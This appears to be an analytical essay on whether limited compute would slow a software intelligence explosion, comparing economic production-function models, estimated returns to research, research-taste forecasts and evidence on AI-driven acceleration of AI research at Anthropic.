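This argument can support a forecast of slow progress as well as one of rapid progress. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) describes how a sceptic could argue that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ideas take more experiments. If the success rate falls from one in 10 to one in 100, the same chips need ten times as long to find the next success, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

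Davidson answers that researchers need experiments, rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A tenfold efficiency gain would cancel the fall in the hit rate.

A separate problem with the second premise is that a search will miss a technique that its score undervalues, as the case of RLHF showed. Machines can now do this kind of discovery only where people have already built a good test, or where AI learns to build one.

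### Gains that appear only at scale

1. Most of the measured gain in efficiency came from a few scale-dependent innovations.
2. Small experiments can miss such innovations, and small models benefit little from them.
3. Finding and using the best ideas therefore takes large training runs.
4. On a fixed stock of chips, neither better insight nor faster search can supply those runs.

Forethought calculates from Gundlach's results that algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept scaling up, but only 155 times as efficient for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for the first group and every 13 months for the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

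Using a scale-dependent technique takes a lot of compute, but discovering one may not, as the small experiments on the Transformer suggest. A company that stops adding chips today can still do enormous training runs, so it can benefit from any technique that helps at that scale.

Forethought thinks scale dependence can count for or against an intelligence explosion. Past progress on fixed compute was slower than people believed, which suggests that future progress would also be slower than they expect. But each increase in scale may open up a new set of useful algorithms. If an explosion began with training runs of 10³² FLOP, there might be many algorithms to find that are useless at 10²⁷.

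Scale can also make up for poor taste, because it can make a good idea's advantage so large that hardly anyone could overlook it. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one.

### Ideas found several times

1. Separate teams often reached the same idea within months, as they did with attention.
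2. Those ideas must have been waiting for something other than more thought, such as faster chips or an earlier technique.
3. More proposers would mostly repeat one another's work.

Suppose the prerequisites for a technique take 24 months to arrive, and researchers then take 6 months to find the technique. Ten times as many equally good researchers might cut the 6 months to 0.6, but the total would only fall from 30 months to 24.6.

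But research produces many of the prerequisites. If 12 of the 24 months of waiting were for better software and 12 were for chips, a tenfold speed-up in research would cut the software wait to 1.2 months, as well as cutting the 6 months of research to 0.6. The chip wait would still be 12 months, so the total would be 13.8 months, less than half the original 30.

Besides adding proposers, automation could reduce the waste that arises when people work in parallel, which economists call "stepping on toes": ten people usually achieve less in a month than one person does in ten months. Eth and Davidson expect this effect to be smaller for AI systems, which can copy themselves and share databases. AI can also work faster, which avoids the problem altogether. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold increase in research labour to giving every researcher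 ten days for each calendar day, and stresses that this is worth far more than turning each researcher into a team of ten.

### Why neither insight nor search settles the speed

Someone who knew exactly how people had discovered every technique would still need to know what the tests require and whether AI has taste.

| How discovery works | Fast progress on fixed chips if | Slow progress on fixed chips if |
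|---|---|---|
| By insight | AI learns to recognise good ideas, and small tests confirm them | Only people recognise them, or each one needs a large test |
| By search | Tests are small and their scores reliable | Tests are large, or good candidates become much rarer |

The arguments about insight and search thus meet at the same question: how far can more or better thinking replace compute?

### What unlimited labour could achieve

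Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine:

Y = (aLʳ + (1 − a)Kʳ)^(1/r)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, L is research labour (human or AI) and K is compute for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of labour, and r sets how easily one input replaces the other. For convenience, L, K and Y equal 1 at today's levels.

If r is negative, the inputs are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. As L grows without limit, Lʳ shrinks to zero and leaves

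Y = (1 − a)^(1/r) × K

With a = 0.5, K = 1 and r = −0.5, this is 0.5⁻² = 4. Unlimited labour, however clever, would speed up software progress to at most four times today's rate. The table also shows the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which many economists use instead of r. An elasticity below 1 means the inputs are complements.

| r | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
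|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first tenfold increase in labour gives similar results in every row, but the results differ greatly with further increases. A company could therefore see large gains from early automation without learning whether a low ceiling would limit later gains. The ceiling also depends on the weight a. With r = −0.5, changing a from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the ceiling from 4 to 25.

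Davidson reports that economic estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He quotes an Epoch AI article that used an elasticity of 0.7, estimated from US manufacturing, which corresponds to r of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. The article concluded that complementarity this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

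Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Managers who suddenly have twice the staff can eventually reorganise the work, and AI developers could likewise turn to research that uses more thought and less compute. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

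A reader commenting on Davidson's article objects to the formula itself. If a company started with today's chips but only one slow researcher, r = −0.4 would cap the benefit of hiring at about sixfold, which is absurd. The formula is also symmetric, so it limits what extra compute can do without extra labour. Yet according to the commenter, the compute available for experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and labour by only three or four. A ceiling calculated from today's position makes sense only if labour and compute are roughly in balance today, which nobody has shown.

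### Where research taste enters

Better taste could enter the formula in two places, and the result depends on which one is used. If an AI researcher with twice the taste counts as two researchers, better taste raises L but leaves the ceiling unchanged.

But taste also raises the hit rate of experiments, and doubling the hit rate shortens a search as much as doubling the compute does. On that reasoning, taste multiplies K. An AI that doubled the hit rate would double every ceiling in the table, from 32 to 64, from 4 to 8 and from 2 to 4.

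There is little evidence on how large this effect could be. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times, which exceeds the ceiling of 4 for r = −0.5. Anyone who accepts both numbers has to treat taste as more than extra labour, but eight guesses are weak evidence for doing so.

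Taste can raise the hit rate of experiments to 100% at most. If 10% of plausible changes to a Transformer help, as the large trials suggest, perfect foresight would avoid at most nine out of ten tests. Larger benefits from taste would have to come from choosing ideas with bigger effects, designing smaller experiments or finding better problems. Attention and RLHF are examples of how valuable such choices can be.

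### Two estimates from the same industry

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first empirical estimate of how well compute and labour substitute for each other in frontier AI research, and got two opposite results.

The baseline model treats research compute and labour as strong substitutes, with an elasticity above 1, so r is positive and there is no ceiling. The alternative model accounts for experiments near the frontier getting larger as the largest models do, and the estimated elasticity falls to about zero. r then becomes a very large negative number and Y is the smaller of L and K, so extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute.

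Whitfill and Wu say their data were limited, particularly on research compute and wages. But better data might not resolve the disagreement, which comes from an assumption about which experiments matter.

Davidson argues against the pessimistic assumption that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so fewer of these experiments were possible. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

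This argument is weaker than it looks, because scale-dependent techniques can keep measured efficiency rising even while researchers find fewer good ideas.

The individual histories also differ. The Transformer came from small experiments and Chinchilla from large ones, so there may be no single value of r for AI research. Davidson makes a related point. The formula treats a research programme as a chain, which fails at its weakest link, but if there are several independent routes to better AI, developers need only one that doesn't depend on large experiments.

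Other inputs could still hold progress back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, the compute for final training runs and the compute needed to run AI researchers. If a company has a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments and for final training runs.

### When feedback speeds up and when it fizzles

The production function gives the speed of progress for a fixed amount of labour. In a software intelligence explosion, the labour grows as the software improves, because the same chips can run more or better automated researchers. Eth and Davidson ask whether this growth can outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. They focus on the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far.

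The threshold is 1. Suppose AI does all the research, in proportion to how good the software is, and the first doubling of software takes three months:

- With a return of 2, the second doubling takes 2.1 months and the third 1.5. The doublings get shorter so quickly that an unlimited number would fit into about ten months. Physical limits would end the process before then.
- With a return of 1, every doubling takes three months.
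- With a return of 0.5, the doublings take 3, 6 and 12 months, and progress fizzles out.

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimates of how research effort and efficiency grew in several fields. The central estimate of the return is 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form. After allowing for improvements these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guess that the return for AI software is between 1 and 4.

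Compute was growing in all these fields, which may explain part of their progress. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute grew together in the past and compute now stops growing, a return of 1.4 drops to 0.55 × 1.4 = 0.77, which is below the threshold. It returns to 1.4 if, as Davidson expects, the compute needed for experiments falls at the same rate as software improves. The same historical data can therefore lead to a forecast of a fizzle or an explosion, depending on this assumption.

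In Epoch AI's more recent article, Anson Ho's best guess for software progress is now about tenfold a year instead of threefold, which by itself would raise the estimated returns several-fold. But he also finds that existing models of the explosion overstate the contribution of research effort, because they ignore the part of that progress that came from larger training runs. Ho leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, and adds that if techniques with huge gains at fixed compute were easy to find, people would probably have found them already. He makes an exception for data, which might improve quickly without more chips, for example through new training environments for reinforcement learning.

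The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year. Ho guesses about 15% for a nearly identical event.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, builds its forecasts around research taste. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the automation of research into three stages. AI first takes over all coding, then acquires the research taste of the best human researcher, at which point people are no longer needed for AI research, and finally improves itself.

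In the AI Futures Project's model, taste is how much value a project gets from each experiment, so it multiplies the value of the available compute. Better coding helps less and less once experiments are scarce. The fastest scenarios include a "taste-only singularity", in which AI's taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even without more compute or better code. In other scenarios, the acceleration fades until more chips arrive. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

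This puts the argument about rare insight into numbers, and its results have changed a great deal. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, put his median date for fully automated coding in mid-2032. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added ways to set the model using companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers in the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but their dates hardly changed.

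The forecasts changed a lot three months later. In the latest version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that matches the best human researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast.

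Even the most aggressive earlier version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. The February date relies on outcomes that the model rated unlikely, and the model had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why it failed. The straight-line extrapolation avoids that problem, but it assumes that taste will keep improving at its recent rate.

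### What the speed-up at Anthropic can show

The evidence behind this change came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

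Cotra works backwards from the doubling to the labour it would take:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must be improving two to three times as fast.
2. Algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and r = 0, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about 10.

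Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is surprisingly close. Kwa (2026) calculates that an eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

Tadepalli suggests instead that part of the acceleration came from an increase in research compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute as the cause. In Greenblatt's model, quadrupling both labour and research compute makes software progress four times as fast, while quadrupling labour alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. After allowing for more research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

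We can infer little about the ceiling from these numbers. With 12 times the labour and the same compute, the production function gives speed-ups of 3.5, 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8 for r = 0, −0.2, −0.5 and −1. Cotra's range of two to three fits the middle two values best, and METR's range is too wide to exclude any of the four. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that no bottlenecks have been observed. That is good evidence about the next year or so, but a bottleneck that limits progress to four times its old speed would be hard to detect while progress is only twice as fast.

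The acceleration is more informative about insight. If AI caused most of it, then automating code and experiments can double the pace of progress before any AI system has publicly invented a major technique. That is far more than the 1.15-fold gain in the earlier estimate. In that case, either engineering was a larger part of the work than assumed in the argument about rare insight, or the models inside Anthropic already contribute more judgement than outsiders can see.

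### How far human history carries over

All four arguments rely on a record of research done by people, who read slowly, write code slowly and can't copy themselves. AI systems that do research differ from people in ways that make some parts of that record a poor basis for forecasts.

Hinton set dropout aside for seven years after one careless test. A company running thousands of copies of an AI researcher could retest every rejected idea with better settings, although each test would still use compute. But copies of one model tend to make the same guesses. If 200 copies all make the same 1-in-200 guess, their chance of success stays at 0.5%, compared with 63% for 200 teams making independent guesses at the same odds. The models in Prime Intellect's contest had similar ideas. Human research had many independent schools and rivalries, so its history may overstate what a large population of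 AI researchers would find.

A model that has read most of the literature depends less on chance to find relevant ideas than human researchers do. Hinton, for example, probably didn't know of Hanson's earlier work, and he returned to dropout only after a chance reminder. People found AdamW and DPO by comparing formulas, which a model could do systematically. Because so many techniques recombined known parts, forecasts based on the human record may underestimate machines here. But models can't read about unpublished failures unless their own company kept a record of them.

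Much of the delay in these histories came from engineering, such as building the infrastructure for RLHF. AI can shorten delays like these, but it can't shorten the weeks it takes to train a large model as much. Eth and Davidson treat training time as a separate obstacle to an intelligence explosion. They think shorter training runs could overcome it as algorithms become more efficient.

Researchers have never had to improve neural networks for long on a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation these forecasts describe. This limits every comparison with the historical record.

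### Observations that would favour each argument

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insight is the bottleneck | Coding becomes fully automatic, but progress speeds up only when models get better at choosing experiments | Progress keeps accelerating while people still choose the ideas |
| Discovery is search | Agents find new kinds of technique whenever they get more tests | Ten times as many tests produce only more variants of known methods |
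| The best gains need scale | Techniques that win small tests keep failing in large runs | Small runs reliably predict which techniques will win at large scale |
| More proposers add little | Separate groups of agents keep finding the same techniques | Their useful discoveries rarely overlap |

Companies could estimate how many useful techniques are within their agents' reach with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two groups of agents, working separately, each find 20 useful techniques. If 16 are the same, the pool contains only about 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, and a third group would add little. If only two are the same, the pool contains about 200. The groups would have to use different models, because copies of the same model would tend to find the same techniques and make the pool look too small.

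Measuring the role of compute requires a controlled trial, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised experiments. A company could give some teams twice as much compute as otherwise similar teams and compare their progress. One trial wouldn't be enough, because when labour and compute are in balance, doubling compute has almost the same effect for every value of r in the table. The effects differ more as AI labour grows. Once labour has risen tenfold, doubling compute should make progress 1.4 times as fast if r = 0, 1.7 times if r = −0.5 and 1.8 times if r = −1. If the benefit of extra compute rises from one trial to the next as companies add AI researchers, progress is getting closer to a ceiling.
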